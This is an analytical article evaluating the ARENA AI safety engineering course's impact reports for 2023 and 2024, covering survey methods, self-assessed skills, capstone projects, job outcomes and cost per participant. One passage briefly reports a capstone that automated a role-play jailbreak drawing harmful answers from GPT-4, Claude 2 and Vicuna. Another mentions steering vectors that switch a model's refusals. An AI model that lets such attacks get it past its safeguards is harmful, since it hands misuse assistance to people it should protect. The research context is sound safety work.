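# The ARENA 4.0 impact report: evaluating an AI safety training course in London, 2024

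## The ARENA course and its first impact report, 2023

The Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, or ARENA, is a four-to-five-week course in London that teaches machine learning engineering to people who want to work on AI safety, which aims to keep AI systems from doing serious harm. Much of that work is called alignment, which means getting AI systems to pursue what people intend. Callum McDougall founded the course, and ARENA ran it for the eighth time in May and June 2026. In late 2024 ARENA published an evaluation of its fourth cohort ("ARENA 4.0"), written by Chloe Li, James Hindmarch and James Fox. An evaluation of the second cohort had come out in September 2023, and the goals and promises it set out are useful for judging the later one.

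### Origins, format and funding

ARENA was modelled on the Machine Learning for Alignment Bootcamp (MLAB), which the AI safety organisation Redwood Research first ran with Lightcone Infrastructure in Berkeley in January 2022. Habryka and Buck (2021), in *Apply to the ML for Alignment Bootcamp (MLAB) in Berkeley*, offered about 20 people three weeks of intensive teaching by engineers from alignment organisations, with all expenses covered. In the end 28 people took part, and several were working full-time on alignment within months, according to Buck and Nadeau (2022) in *Apply to the second ML for Alignment Bootcamp (MLAB 2) in Berkeley*. McDougall attended the second MLAB and has written that he afterwards quit his job to work on alignment.

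According to McDougall, the first ARENA ran about a year before the 2023 report and had only five full-time participants. O'Rourke and McDougall write in *ARENA 2.0* that the team built the second run's curriculum from MLAB, researcher Jacob Hilton's deep learning curriculum, and feedback on the first run. The team also adopted MLAB's emphasis on exercises, in which participants write working code instead of only reading about it.

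A typical day runs from nine to five. ARENA's April 2023 call for applicants describes a short set of morning readings, followed by structured coding exercises done through pair programming. Teaching assistants (TAs) give lectures and help participants who get stuck. For online participants in the third cohort, McDougall and O'Rourke (2023), in *AI Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator (ARENA)*, planned a daily lecture of 15 to 60 minutes on the ideas behind that day's exercises. The course becomes less structured over time. Participants choose among optional exercises, and in the last week they do a small research project, the capstone.

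The surveys rate each subject in the course separately. Participants start with the basics of neural networks and then build a transformer, the kind of network behind large language models (LLMs). Next they study mechanistic interpretability, which examines a network's internal parts to find out how it computes its outputs. The course also covers reinforcement learning (RL), which trains a model by rewarding some of its actions, and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which the rewards derive from human judgements. The 2023 course also had a chapter on "training at scale", about spreading the training of big models over many processors. In 2024 the course added LLM evaluations, or evals, which test what a language model can do or tends to do, especially where that could be dangerous.

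Most of ARENA's money has come from Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving. Its first grant to ARENA was $18,800 in February 2023. For the second cohort, it recommended two larger grants: $223,569 for Conjecture, an AI company that was to host the programme, and $146,165 for the charity AI Safety Support. Good Ventures' *AI Safety Support — AI Safety Technical Program* (2023) dates the latter to May. The two grants total about $370,000, or some $23,000 per person if all of it went on that cohort and the 16 people who answered the exit survey were the whole cohort. Neither condition is certain, but O'Rourke and McDougall themselves called the programme "quite expensive to run" and thought they could keep most of its value on a much tighter budget.

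Open Philanthropy's *Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator AI Safety Technical Program 2024* (2024) files ARENA under "capacity building" and gives the purpose as equipping people to contribute to alignment in technical roles. The rationale for funding a course rather than research directly is that the field is short of people who can do the work. TARA's *Widening AI Safety's Talent Pipeline*, a report on a similar part-time course, describes a bottleneck in the supply of talent, and O'Rourke and McDougall see the bottleneck in hands-on engineering experience. They argue that universities lag behind (their participants reported that their undergraduate courses had not covered transformers) and that teaching oneself is hard. These views are plausible, but they come from people who run such courses, and whether newcomers or jobs were scarcer turned out to be contentious in 2023.

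### What the 2023 survey found

ARENA 2.0 ran for six weeks, from 22 May to 30 June 2023, in an office shared with MATS, a programme that pairs new alignment researchers with mentors. O'Rourke and McDougall aimed to teach participants the machine learning skills needed for alignment research, motivate them to work in alignment and take the career steps towards it, and help them form "inside views", meaning their own opinions about the competing research agendas.

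The main instrument was an exit survey, for which O'Rourke and McDougall report 16 responses. The team had expected 15 to 25 participants, so between about two thirds and nearly all of them responded. To assess the career goal, the team asked how far ARENA had met the needs that applicants had named most often.

| Statement (paraphrased) | Strongly agree | Agree | Neutral | Disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
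| I gained practical skills I would need in my ideal job | 14 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| I have more valuable connections in the field | 13 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| After my capstone I have a clearer idea of independent research | 9 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| I learned more about the subjects that were holding back my career plans | 8 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| I am more confident that I am a good fit for alignment | 5 | 7 | 3 | 1 |

Respondents were most confident that they had gained skills and contacts, and much less confident that the field suited them. This pattern is believable and suggests that they were not just being polite. However, every statement was worded so that agreement was the favourable answer, and with 16 respondents, each person accounts for 6% of the result. O'Rourke and McDougall write that they tried to design the survey to avoid subjective self-reporting. It does not seem to have done so, since agreeing that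 one has gained practical skills is a self-report, and nobody tested the skills.

The curriculum ratings are more informative because they vary by chapter. On a scale of 1 to 10, transformers and interpretability had a median of 9 for both intellectual challenge and well-structured material. Reinforcement learning and training at scale both had a median of 7 for challenge, but only 6 and 5, respectively, for structure. Participants who had come to learn RLHF or large-scale training said they had learned a little, and wanted to build things from first principles instead of calling ready-made libraries that hid the details. O'Rourke and McDougall attributed much of the gap to fewer people having tested the later chapters before the course began. They decided to drop training at scale as a separate chapter and move its most important parts elsewhere.

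The team also asked whether participants could have learned each subject without ARENA, which is a question about the *counterfactual*, or what would have happened without the course. Interpretability and training at scale both scored 8 out of 10 for being out of reach otherwise, even though training at scale had the worst marks for structure. A high counterfactual score can therefore mean that a subject is rarely taught elsewhere, not necessarily that ARENA taught it well. In 2024 the team instead asked how many weeks participants would have needed to learn the material alone, using ARENA's own exercises. This estimate, the counterfactual learning time, removes part of the problem because it assumes the material is available.

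The material was free online. By September 2023 the exercise site had received more than 2,800 unique visitors, and 6 of the 15 people in interpretability researcher Neel Nanda's MATS group rated it among their three most helpful resources. O'Rourke and McDougall concede that this probably makes the classroom version slightly less valuable relative to the online one, but they think a live class is one of the fastest ways to get feedback on the exercises and improve them.

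### Capstones, jobs and promises

Besides the survey, O'Rourke and McDougall cited the capstone projects as evidence, which they said had far exceeded their expectations. One group studied how a maze-solving network comes to pursue the wrong goal. Another automated an attack that bypasses a language model's safeguards by getting it to play a character. In tests across 43 categories of misuse, the attack produced harmful answers from GPT-4, Claude 2 and Vicuna 33B. A third project traced the flow of information inside language models, and a fourth looked for "truth directions" in the internal activity of GPT2-XL. This is real research for people finishing a six-week course. But O'Rourke and McDougall had said a successful capstone would show that participants could work unsupervised, and these four are weaker evidence of that because the organisers picked them as the most impressive and three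 had named mentors.

There were few job outcomes to count yet. Recruiters from OpenAI and Anthropic had asked the team about promising participants. OpenAI hired one participant for its dangerous-capability evaluations team, and another reached the final round for a research engineering post at DeepMind. O'Rourke and McDougall called this "somewhat strong positive evidence" of success. That seems generous for one hire and one finalist, and nothing shows whether either person needed ARENA to get there. A *counterfactual placement*, a job that someone would not have got without the course, is much harder to establish than a placement. O'Rourke and McDougall were more careful elsewhere, noting that many participants were undergraduates who would not have jobs for another year or two.

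The team measured the third goal least. They asked how participants' opinions had changed, but noted that there is no correct belief to score the answers against. They admitted that the reading groups had lacked organisation and that interpretability had taken up a very large share of the time. They were also surprised that several people left more interested in AI governance than when they arrived, although the course was aimed at engineering.

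O'Rourke and McDougall knew that the evidence was weak and planned to improve it. They would find a way to measure success on the open-ended exercises, so that they could judge learning by something other than self-report. They would also set standard reporting requirements for capstones, and they wanted a way to mark each one on depth of understanding, originality, teamwork, clarity and replicability, and engineering quality. In about six months, they would ask participants what they were doing, whether ARENA had helped them get hired, and whether they were using the skills and contacts they had gained. The 2024 evaluation again relied mainly on surveys.

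### Training people for the wrong side?

The first objection in the comments came from a reader who had only skimmed the results and wrote that it "sounds like you successfully trained a cohort of potential capabilities researchers". Capabilities research makes AI systems more powerful rather than safer, and it uses nearly the same engineering skills as safety research. If enough graduates went into capabilities research, a course meant to reduce the danger from AI could increase that danger.

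McDougall agreed that the report should have discussed this better. He replied that the team had selected strongly for people who already knew about alignment and had put them among alignment researchers for six weeks. Every participant had chosen an alignment-related capstone without being required to, and nearly half were still working on theirs. Participants' median estimate of their chance of pursuing a career in technical AI safety was over 70%, though McDougall acknowledged that such answers aren't necessarily reliable. Even at face value, a figure not far above 70% leaves a fair chance of doing other work, which need not be capabilities work.

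The commenter then turned from motives to the job market, arguing that safety work is unstable, pays less and has fewer openings, so people could end up applying for capabilities jobs they would rather not take. The commenter added that what people do in their first year is a poor guide to where they will be in two or three, and thought that ARENA was choosing its participants well. McDougall answered that all five members of the first cohort had gone on to things he was excited about, including internships at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, interpretability work at EleutherAI and independent research on a grant. He also thought that courses like these draw people towards alignment through friendships and motivation, as MLAB had done for him.

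He then said he would change his mind if check-ins a year or more later found a "nontrivial fraction" of ARENA or MLAB participants working on capabilities, which did not seem at all likely to him. He deserves credit for making this prediction publicly, but he put no number on "nontrivial", and the prediction can't be tested unless somebody does the check-ins.

A participant from the second cohort then commented that there was "a good chance I work in capabilities next year". This person mostly wanted to do alignment and was applying to several labs, but had been without full funding for months and preferred capabilities work to quantitative trading or other jobs outside machine learning. The participant also defended McDougall, saying that he had taken reasonable steps and that competent technical researchers can't be trained without giving them the skills for capabilities work. This is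 only one case, but careful selection can't prevent cases like it, since nothing was wrong with the person's motives. The report had described jobs at the top safety labs as rare and highly competitive, but had offered the OpenAI hire and the DeepMind finalist as evidence that there were enough of them.

The team had a similar worry about the teaching material. In an appendix, O'Rourke and McDougall listed three subjects they would like to teach: evaluations, adversarial attacks, and scalable oversight (ways of supervising AI on tasks that people struggle to check). They held all three back from the third cohort, except as options for the final project, because they wanted to work more with experts first and because good, widely available teaching material on any of these subjects might help capabilities research.

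### The third cohort

McDougall and O'Rourke scheduled ARENA 3.0 for 8 January to 2 February 2024. They cut the course from six weeks to four, greatly extended the interpretability chapter, and replaced the capstone at the end with replicating a published paper. The course took place at the London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA), a shared office. LASR Labs, a research programme based there, describes LISA as a hub for organisations such as Apollo Research and BlueDot Impact. Eleven people took part, and McDougall was a teaching assistant throughout.

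No impact report on ARENA 3.0 can be found. McDougall's list of forum posts includes the 2.0 report from September 2023, the call for the third cohort that November, and a July 2024 piece on how ARENA makes its course material, but nothing on the third cohort's results. The 2024 evaluation gives little more than that cohort's size, length and staffing. There are therefore no public ratings to show whether the changes of early 2024 fixed the weak chapters. The next published figures come from a cohort three times as large, under a new team.

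## The autumn 2024 course: who was selected and what they learned

ARENA published the evaluation of its fourth cohort on 27 November 2024, nearly eight weeks after the course ended. Chloe Li analysed the data and wrote the text with James Hindmarch, and James Fox reviewed and edited it. Like the 2023 report, it was produced by people who had helped run the course it evaluates. Li led the course and designed the curriculum with Hindmarch, and Fox was the director. They concluded that the course had succeeded by their own four criteria.

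Those criteria were to find high-quality participants, teach them the machine learning skills needed for safety work, bring them into the AI safety community, and speed up their move into AI safety careers. The third also included "legitimising" AI safety, so that participants would see it as a serious field to work in. The team published no thresholds, so it is hard to know what result they would have counted as a failure.

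### A bigger course with a new team

The course ran at LISA from 2 September to 4 October 2024, with a week each on the fundamentals of neural networks (optional), transformers and mechanistic interpretability, LLM evaluations, reinforcement learning, and the capstone. It had 33 participants, up from 11 in ARENA 3.0, and lasted five weeks instead of four. A new team ran it, and TAs took turns teaching, whereas McDougall had taught ARENA 3.0 throughout. The office was also bigger, with 80 to 100 people from AI safety organisations, academia and other programmes.

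The class tripled in size and rotating TAs took over from its founder, changes that could easily have made the teaching worse. Participants rated the teaching 8.3 out of 10, which suggests that nothing went badly wrong, but there is no rating from the third course for comparison.

The evals week was the main change to the content. The previous team had held evals back in 2023, partly for fear of helping capabilities research, a concern the ARENA 4.0 report doesn't mention. The new team added the week because evals had become a crucial part of AI safety and they knew of no high-quality teaching material on safety evals.

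To assess the course, the team surveyed participants on the first and last days and relied mostly on the last-day answers. The surveys included ratings out of 7 or 10, multiple-choice questions and open questions. The team highlighted keywords in the open answers, grouped them into themes and counted how many participants mentioned each theme. One participant could count towards several themes.

### Who got in

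The team chose 33 people from about 350 applicants. Those chosen came from the US, the UK, the EU, India, South Africa and elsewhere. Ten had more than four years' experience as software engineers, and four had a PhD or were working towards one. Just over half had a bachelor's degree as their highest qualification, and about a third had a master's.

ARENA concludes that selection "worked effectively". These CVs show that the team found capable people, but not that it found the best 33 of the 350. Establishing that would require some idea of how the others would have done, or at least whether participants' scores in the coding test and interviews predicted how well they coped with the course. The team withheld some details of the selection process to avoid problems in later rounds. That is reasonable, since applicants who knew too much about the process could prepare for it, but it leaves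 outsiders little to assess.

ARENA's report on the next cohort gives the main selection criteria, and its wording implies that they had not changed. The team looks for technical aptitude, especially in programming, and for people who are likely to go into AI safety rather than general AI development. Readers had argued about the second criterion in 2023, and the 2024 report doesn't show how well the team can judge it.

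The team was more critical of the timetable. Applications opened on 6 July and closed on 20 July, the coding test followed at the end of the month, and interviews ended on 7 August. Successful applicants then had less than a month to arrange five weeks away from work. Several told the team that this was too little time, and the team thought it had probably lost strong candidates because of it. Such short notice also favours people who are between jobs or can easily take leave, and they may not be the people with the most to contribute.

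### The taught weeks

For each compulsory week, the team asked participants to rate out of 7 how confident they were that they could do certain technical tasks. It also asked how long each week's material, compulsory or not, would have taken them to learn without TAs, lectures or pair programming.

| Week | Participants | Average confidence at the end (out of 7) | Average estimate of weeks needed to learn it alone |
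|---|---|---|---|
| Fundamentals (optional) | 25 | not asked | 2.3 |
| Transformers and interpretability | 33 | 5.64 | 3.7 |
| LLM evaluations | 33 | 6.0 | 1.6 |
| Reinforcement learning | 33 | 5.44 | 3.2 |

The fundamentals week covered PyTorch, a standard library for building neural networks, and backpropagation, the method for calculating how to adjust a network's settings during training. In the interpretability week, participants trained transformers and replicated results from well-known papers. For example, they looked for induction heads, the parts of a transformer that recognise a repeated sequence and continue it. They also worked with linear probes, simple classifiers that test whether a network's internal activity contains particular information. The reinforcement learning week went from the basics to PPO, a widely used training algorithm, and then to RLHF on language models.

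In the evals week, participants began with threat modelling, which means working out how a model could cause harm before deciding what to test. They then used language models to generate test questions and built LLM agents, which can take actions with software tools. They also learned to use Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's library for running evals.

The team saw the 6.0 for this week as a positive sign for new material. A separate feedback form on the evals week was less positive, with averages of 4.9 out of 7 for enjoyment and 5.0 for usefulness. Only 12 of the 33 participants filled it in, and they may not have been typical. The most common complaint was about bugs in the code, which is understandable in a first run. Participants particularly liked the first day's threat modelling and the work on testing agents for dangerous capabilities. The team decided that too much of the week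 had gone to writing prompts by hand and too little to agents and the software that runs evals.

For the course as a whole, participants rated the exercises 8.5 out of 10 for enjoyment and about 7.5 for difficulty.

### Where the 10.2 weeks come from

The report's headline figure for learning is that participants would have needed 10.2 weeks to learn the whole course alone. But the four weekly averages in the table add up to 10.8. ARENA doesn't explain the difference. The optional first week probably does, because only 25 of the 33 participants took it. The three compulsory weeks add up to 8.5, and if the fundamentals count only for the people who took them, the average per participant is:

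8.5 + 2.3 × 25/33 ≈ 10.2

This is a reconstruction, and the next report gives some reason to doubt it. For the fifth cohort, ARENA reported a total of 9.3 weeks, which is the sum of that cohort's four weekly averages (2.2, 3.1, 2.7 and 1.3), although only 23 of its 28 participants took the fundamentals. The same method would have given 10.8 for 2024. Either the team changed its method or the 10.2 has another explanation, such as participants skipping a question. The difference is small, but it affects comparisons between the two cohorts.

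The time saved is less than 10.2 weeks because participants also spent time on the course. According to the reconstruction, the average participant spent about 3.8 weeks on the taught material and therefore saved about 6.5 weeks. Most of the saving came from interpretability (2.7 weeks) and reinforcement learning (2.2 weeks). The evals week saved only 0.6 weeks, or about three working days.

These estimates are uncertain because participants had to guess what would have happened without the course. METR (2026), which evaluates AI systems, warns that answers to counterfactual questions can be far from reality. In its study from early 2025, people overestimated AI's effect on the time they spent on tasks by 40 percentage points on average. That study was about AI tools, so the size of the error doesn't carry over to a training course, but an error in the same direction would mean that ARENA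 saved people less time than they thought. METR still considers such surveys useful alongside other evidence.

The question, as ARENA describes it, also doesn't specify full-time weeks, so participants may have interpreted "weeks" differently. Ten weeks of evening study might be less work than four weeks at LISA.

On the other hand, the estimate could understate the course's value, because it assumes that participants would have finished the material on their own. Many people who start a demanding technical course alone give up, and others never start. For them, the alternative to ARENA was not learning the material at all, which an estimate in weeks doesn't measure.

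### Confidence and skill

The team writes that the exercise ratings and the 10.2 weeks show that ARENA is "successfully achieving its upskilling goals". The survey can't support this, because the report gives no starting score for skills. The team surveyed participants on the first day, but the only before-and-after comparison in the report is about whether AI safety was the right field for them. The average of 5.64 out of 7 in interpretability could have risen from 2 or from 5. A starting score of 5 is possible for some participants, since the team's breakdown of their jobs has a category for people already working full-time on alignment research. In 2025, ARENA began to publish skill ratings from both the start and end of the course.

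The weekly figures also give reason to doubt that confidence measures what ARENA taught. Participants were most confident about evals, the week whose material they thought was easiest to learn alone. The simplest explanation is that designing an eval is easier than the other tasks for someone who can already program. The team concluded from the 1.6-week figure that the material needed to be more challenging. The confidence scores for different weeks aren't directly comparable, because each is an average over different tasks.

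A further problem is that people are not very good at judging what they know, and their ratings reflect how they feel about a course more than how much they learned from it. The main evidence is *Self-Assessment of Knowledge* (Sitzmann, Ely and colleagues, 2010), a meta-analysis of 166 studies in education and workplace training. The studies covered 41,237 learners, three quarters of them university students. Learners' ratings of their own knowledge correlated only moderately with what they had learned (about 0.34 on average) and much more strongly with their motivation (about 0.59). Satisfaction was also among the strongest correlates.

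ARENA's participants rated the whole programme 9.1 out of 10 for enjoyment, and a happy, motivated group would probably report high confidence even if it had learned only a moderate amount. The evals week is weak evidence against enjoyment as the explanation, since participants reported their highest confidence for that week but gave it lukewarm enjoyment ratings. However, those ratings come from only 12 people.

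Some features of ARENA's course and survey should make its participants' self-assessments more accurate than average. Armstrong and Fukami, in a commentary on the meta-analysis, report that self-assessment matched learning more closely when learners received feedback on their performance and on the accuracy of their self-assessments. ARENA's participants spent weeks writing code and could see whether it worked, which gave them at least the first kind of feedback. The match was also closer when researchers asked learners how much they knew rather than how much their knowledge had increased. ARENA asked about current knowledge, though measuring a gain would also require an earlier score.

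The survey asked about specific tasks rather than knowledge in general, which may also help. In language learning, *A meta-analysis of self-assessment and language performance in language testing and assessment* covered 67 studies and found a higher overall correlation of 0.466, which varied with the kind of criteria learners had for judging themselves. Even so, that correlation explains only about a fifth of the variation in performance.

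Correlations also can't show whether a group's average self-rating is accurate, because they only measure whether the people who rate themselves highest are the ones who perform best. If everyone in a cohort overrated themselves by two points, the correlation could still be perfect. So this research is a good reason not to treat 5.64 as a test score, but it doesn't show whether the true figure is higher or lower. Armstrong and Fukami cite earlier work in which weaker learners tended to overrate themselves and stronger ones to underrate themselves. Because this group was so selective, some participants may have been too modest.

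Like ARENA, 43% of studies over the preceding decade had treated self-assessments as evidence of learning, according to Armstrong and Fukami. ARENA's team has since conceded, in its report on the seventh cohort, that self-assessment is an imperfect way to measure improvement in skills. Confidence can still be valuable in itself. When the team asked participants for the most valuable thing they had gained, it was the third most common answer, and one person mentioned the confidence to "implement code/formulas/concepts from papers". The team argues that people with this confidence will learn faster after the course. That is plausible, but a survey on the last day is too early to test it.

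A direct test would not have been difficult, because ARENA already set applicants a coding test and could have given participants comparable problems on the first and last days.

### Two capstone projects

The capstone, a week-long research project, is the closest thing to a test of skill in the 2024 report. It is a work sample, which Armstrong and Fukami list among the suitable ways to assess skills. ARENA says the team was particularly impressed with the capstones and links to two of them. The team chose which two to show, and each was made by a pair, so they cover four of the 33 participants. The previous team had hoped to mark capstones, but the report contains no marks for them.

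One of the two is Kutasov and Steinberg's *Interpretability of SAE Features Representing Check in ChessGPT*, which took five days. ChessGPT is a small transformer that reads chess games in standard notation and predicts the next character. Kutasov and Steinberg studied it with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into thousands of "features", each of which ideally stands for one thing. Karvonen and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, had proposed using board games to judge such tools, because the features can be checked against the actual state of the board. They had found 30 features that seemed to show perfectly whether the player to move was in check.

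Kutasov and Steinberg asked what these features represented and whether the model used them. Some were more specific than "check", such as one for check by a knight. When the pair increased the activity of all 30, the model became much more likely to move its king, which is good evidence that at least some of the features affect its choices. However, almost half of the autoencoder's features were active mainly at one point in the notation, such as just after a full stop. The pair therefore suspected that many of the 30 had no effect in the cases the original paper examined.

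Their most interesting result came from deleting the plus sign that marks check in chess notation. The sign is redundant, because the moves already determine whether a king is in check. Without it, the 30 features almost never became active, and the model's chance of choosing a legal move fell from about 100% to 60%. Yet the model could predict the plus sign about 97% of the time, so it must have had some way of detecting check without it. The pair could not explain how the model still found as many legal moves as it did. The blogger Prince later described the finding as the model relying on the plus sign instead of working out whether the king was under attack, but that description omits the model's 97% accuracy in predicting the sign.

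This is impressive work for five days. Kutasov and Steinberg found a limit to a published result and were candid about what they couldn't explain. They had help from the TAs and Karvonen, and warned that there might be bugs they hadn't caught.

The second project, *ARENA4.0 Capstone*, is a four-day replication by two people who call themselves "noobs" and tell readers to expect errors. They took a method for finding steering vectors, which are adjustments to a model's internal activity that change its behaviour, and tried it on a much smaller model from Meta's Llama family. The method searches for adjustments at one layer that have a large effect on a later layer. People then look at what each one does, so nobody has to specify the behaviour in advance. The pair trained 128 vectors and found several with a recognisable effect. Some changed the answer's language, and others changed whether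 the model refused a request. They did not attempt every part of the original work.

They also tested how strong the adjustment should be. If it was too weak, little happened, and if it was too strong, the model produced nonsense. To find the best setting, they used a "diversity score" for the model's answers. They expected the answers to become more varied at high strengths, so they were surprised when the score fell. But they define the score as the average *similarity* between answers. If they calculated it that way, the fall means that the answers did become more varied, as they had expected.

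Joseph Bloom, an interpretability researcher who later spoke at ARENA 5.0, commented on what appears to be this project. Bloom called it a good outcome for a week at the end of ARENA because the pair had obtained results, published them and connected them with existing research. That seems a fair judgement of a first project by beginners, though marking the capstones might have caught mistakes like the confusion over the score.

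## Community, jobs and cost in the 2024 report

ARENA's other two criteria were whether participants became part of the AI safety community and whether they moved into AI safety careers sooner. To assess the first, the team again relied on what participants wrote on the last day. To assess the second, it could also count jobs. Readers soon asked how much the course had cost and how much it had contributed to participants getting those jobs.

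### Working at LISA

Participants rated the value of being at LISA 8.9 out of 10, close to the 9.1 they gave for enjoyment of the whole programme. When ARENA asked what had been valuable about the office, participants most often mentioned feeling part of the AI safety community in a way they hadn't before. One met people from Apollo Research and BlueDot Impact who would otherwise have been out of reach. Another learned a few things from a team in the LASR programme that was working on a very similar project. A third wrote that "bumping elbows with senior researchers is wildly valuable".

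The team also asked participants what was the most valuable thing they had gained from the programme as a whole. The most common answer was meeting talented and like-minded people, ahead of machine learning skills and knowledge. ARENA concludes from these answers that running the course in person at an AI safety hub is important.

The comments make this believable, because a chance conversation over lunch is hard to reproduce online. But everyone who answered had been at LISA, so the ratings don't compare it with any alternative. The conclusion also combines the benefits of meeting in person with those of being at a hub. Any room with 33 participants and some good TAs would provide peers and quick help, but access to senior researchers and other programmes comes from being at a hub.

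To separate the benefit of meeting in person from the benefit of being at LISA, ARENA would have to teach the same material to similar people online with live TAs, in person away from other AI safety organisations, and at LISA. The extra cost of LISA would be justified only if that group did sufficiently better on lasting outcomes, such as collaborations or safety jobs a year later. This would be hard for a small team to test, but without some similar comparison, the case for a hub rests on participants' impressions.

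A comment on *A Proposal for a Better ARENA*, a critique by a former ARENA participant and TA, gives some evidence that a taught course is better than studying alone. The commenter, who had helped evaluate a two-week version of the course called ARBOx, wrote that much of its value seemed to come from confidence, motivation and a sense of direction, and thought these would be hard to get from self-study. If so, participants may not need five weeks or LISA to get these benefits.

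The order of the answers has also changed since 2024. In the fifth and eighth cohorts, participants named skills more often than contacts as their most valuable gain, although they rated LISA even more highly. This weakens the argument from the ranking, but people can value the office highly and still think they gained most from the teaching.

Several participants in 2024 reported problems with their accommodation, including maintenance and long journeys to the office, and some said these had affected their learning. ARENA decided to spend more on housing and book it earlier.

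### Jobs and career plans

By the end of the course, four of the 33 participants had full-time AI safety jobs starting within four months. Another 24 were applying for such jobs or planning to. ARENA doesn't say in the text what the other five intended to do. They could have been returning to a degree, undecided, or no longer interested in safety work.

The combined figure of 24 also doesn't show how many people had actually applied for anything. ARENA gave separate figures for later cohorts. In the fifth, 13 people were applying and six were planning to. Of the 26 participants in the eighth, six had confirmed jobs, six were in hiring processes, eight were applying, five planned to apply and one did not intend to. If the 2024 group was similar, perhaps a third of the 24 had only a plan. Since the team selects people who seem likely to go into AI safety, many of them probably had that plan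 before they came.

Participants' average confidence that AI safety was the right field for them rose from 7.7 out of 10 on the first day to 8.2 on the last. ARENA gives the average change per person as 0.6 rather than 0.5, which could be due to rounding or to people who answered only one survey.

ARENA attributes the rise in confidence to the course. That is plausible, since people should learn something about whether technical work suits them by doing it for several weeks. But they also spent those weeks among enthusiastic people who had already chosen the field, and some of the extra confidence may have faded once they got home. Asking them again a few months later would have helped to separate any temporary boost from what they had learned about their fit for the work.

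Two participants became less sure that the field was right for them. ARENA counts this as a benefit too, because the course let them test their fit before changing careers. This is reasonable, since finding out early can save someone years. But if both a rise and a fall in confidence count in the course's favour, the survey question can't show that the course failed. It matters more whether participants' new opinions were right, which the survey couldn't measure.

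Participants also told the team that the programme had ended rather abruptly. In 2025 ARENA therefore made the capstone week partly a careers week, with talks from people at Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute and one-on-one conversations with alumni working in the field.

### What the course cost

ARENA had described the course as a "comparatively low-cost way" for people to test their fit, but the evaluation included no cost figures. The first reader to comment congratulated the team and asked how much funding it had received, since nobody could otherwise compare ARENA with other programmes. The reader also doubted that five weeks with all expenses paid was a cheap way for people to find out that AI safety does not suit them, and said that a hackathon run by the research organisation Apart would be cheaper.

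ARENA replied that it was confident the course was among the most cost-effective of its kind, but gave no figure. It argued that its participants were highly selected, that it paid for travel and accommodation but not stipends, and that the career outcomes were strong. Two people out of 33 turned away from AI safety, which ARENA called "quite a low attrition rate". It added that hackathons can introduce people to the field but don't provide four weeks of training.

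The reader was right that a weekend would be a better place to start if ARENA's main purpose were to let participants test their fit. But ARENA exists mainly to teach, and if the teaching is worth the money, participants can test their fit at no extra cost. The reply is less convincing on cost-effectiveness. The cost of housing one more participant leaves out staff and other costs that the whole group shares. Selectivity helps ARENA's case only up to a point, because the most capable and committed applicants are the most likely to enter the field without help.

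The lack of a stipend raises a similar problem. It saves the funder money, but participants give up several weeks' pay or holiday, and it may affect who comes. In a survey by MATS, 30% of its alumni said they would have taken part without a stipend. Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist who audited 17 programmes including ARENA, points out in *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (2026) that people this motivated are the most likely to have found their way into alignment research anyway. All of ARENA's participants came without a stipend, although a five-week course asks for much less commitment than a longer fellowship.

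A second reader supplied the figure that ARENA hadn't, citing a grant of £245,895 from Open Philanthropy and asking whether it had paid for this cohort. If it paid for this cohort and nothing else, the cost was:

£245,895 / 33 ≈ £7,450 per participant

Open Philanthropy doesn't say which cohort the money was for. The timing fits the fourth cohort, because a later grant page dates this support to July 2024, when applications for that cohort opened. But the grant could also have paid for work between courses, and ARENA might have had money left from its previous grant.

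In 2025 Open Philanthropy recommended the next grant, a much larger £817,200, again without naming any cohorts. The cost per participant depends heavily on how many courses the money had to cover.

| Grant | Cohorts it is assumed to cover | Participants | Grant per participant |
|---|---|---|---|
| £245,895 | 4.0 | 33 | £7,450 |
| £817,200 | 5.0 and 6.0 | 55 | £14,900 |
| £817,200 | 5.0 to 7.0 | 84 | £9,700 |
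| £817,200 | 5.0 to 8.0 | 110 | £7,400 |

Three cohorts seems a natural guess, and would mean the cost per person rose by about 30%. Better housing and smaller classes could explain some of that increase. With four cohorts, the cost per person would not have risen.

The 2024 course looks cheaper than the 2023 one. Its grant was worth about $318,000 when Open Philanthropy converted it to dollars, or $9,600 per participant, compared with a rough estimate of $23,000 per participant for the second cohort. The 2023 course was a week longer and spread its fixed costs over about half as many people.

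The course can also be compared with paying people to study alone. Holton and Yagudin, who evaluated a different programme called AI Safety Camp, found that Long-Term Future Fund grants that involved learning new skills averaged $53,000 a year. At that rate, 10.2 weeks of learning ARENA's material alone would cost about $10,400. A place on the course therefore cost the funder about as much as a grant for self-study, and participants finished the taught material about six weeks sooner. The comparison favours ARENA, but it is rough because it relies on participants' own estimate of their learning time, and the grants may have covered living costs that ARENA's participants had to meet themselves.

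### When the job offers came

The second reader also asked how ARENA had "managed" to get four people through full hiring processes in about four weeks, whether the employers were based at LISA or networking had helped, and what would have happened without the course. The thread contains no reply.

ARENA's later reports suggest that many participants with confirmed jobs had secured them before the course. Eight people in the fifth cohort had confirmed full-time positions in AI safety, mainly as research scientists or doctoral students. ARENA notes that most of them already had these offers when the course began, and came largely because the material would help them do the work better. In the sixth cohort, ARENA counts four people with confirmed offers "to pursue (or to continue pursuing)" such work, so some may have been staying in jobs they already had. In the eighth, all six confirmed offers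 predated the course.

In its 4.0 impact report, ARENA wrote that participants were moving into impactful roles "so quickly after the conclusion of ARENA", and that the results suggested the course was giving people the skills to go directly into safety work. It did not say when the four participants with jobs had received their offers. Given what happened in later cohorts, at least some of them probably already had offers when they arrived.

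That is an inference from other cohorts, and the 2024 group was different. For the fifth cohort, ARENA deliberately chose people with more experience, and eight of the 28 were already alignment researchers. Eight of the 26 people in the eighth cohort came from AI safety work or fellowships. People like these are more likely to arrive with an offer than the software engineers who were more common in 2024. One of the four could also have applied in August and then done better in a September interview because of the course.

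The course could still help someone who already had a job offer. Someone about to start a research job may benefit more from four weeks of practice than someone who never gets one. But the benefit would be better work in a job that ARENA did not help the person get, which a count of jobs doesn't measure. The four therefore can't be counted as people whom ARENA brought into the field.

There is better evidence that LISA leads to job opportunities. Six people in the eighth cohort were in hiring processes, and ARENA reports that two of them were there as a direct result of being at ARENA or LISA. This is the kind of networking effect the second reader had in mind. ARENA calls the two "counterfactual placements", which is premature because neither had yet been hired.

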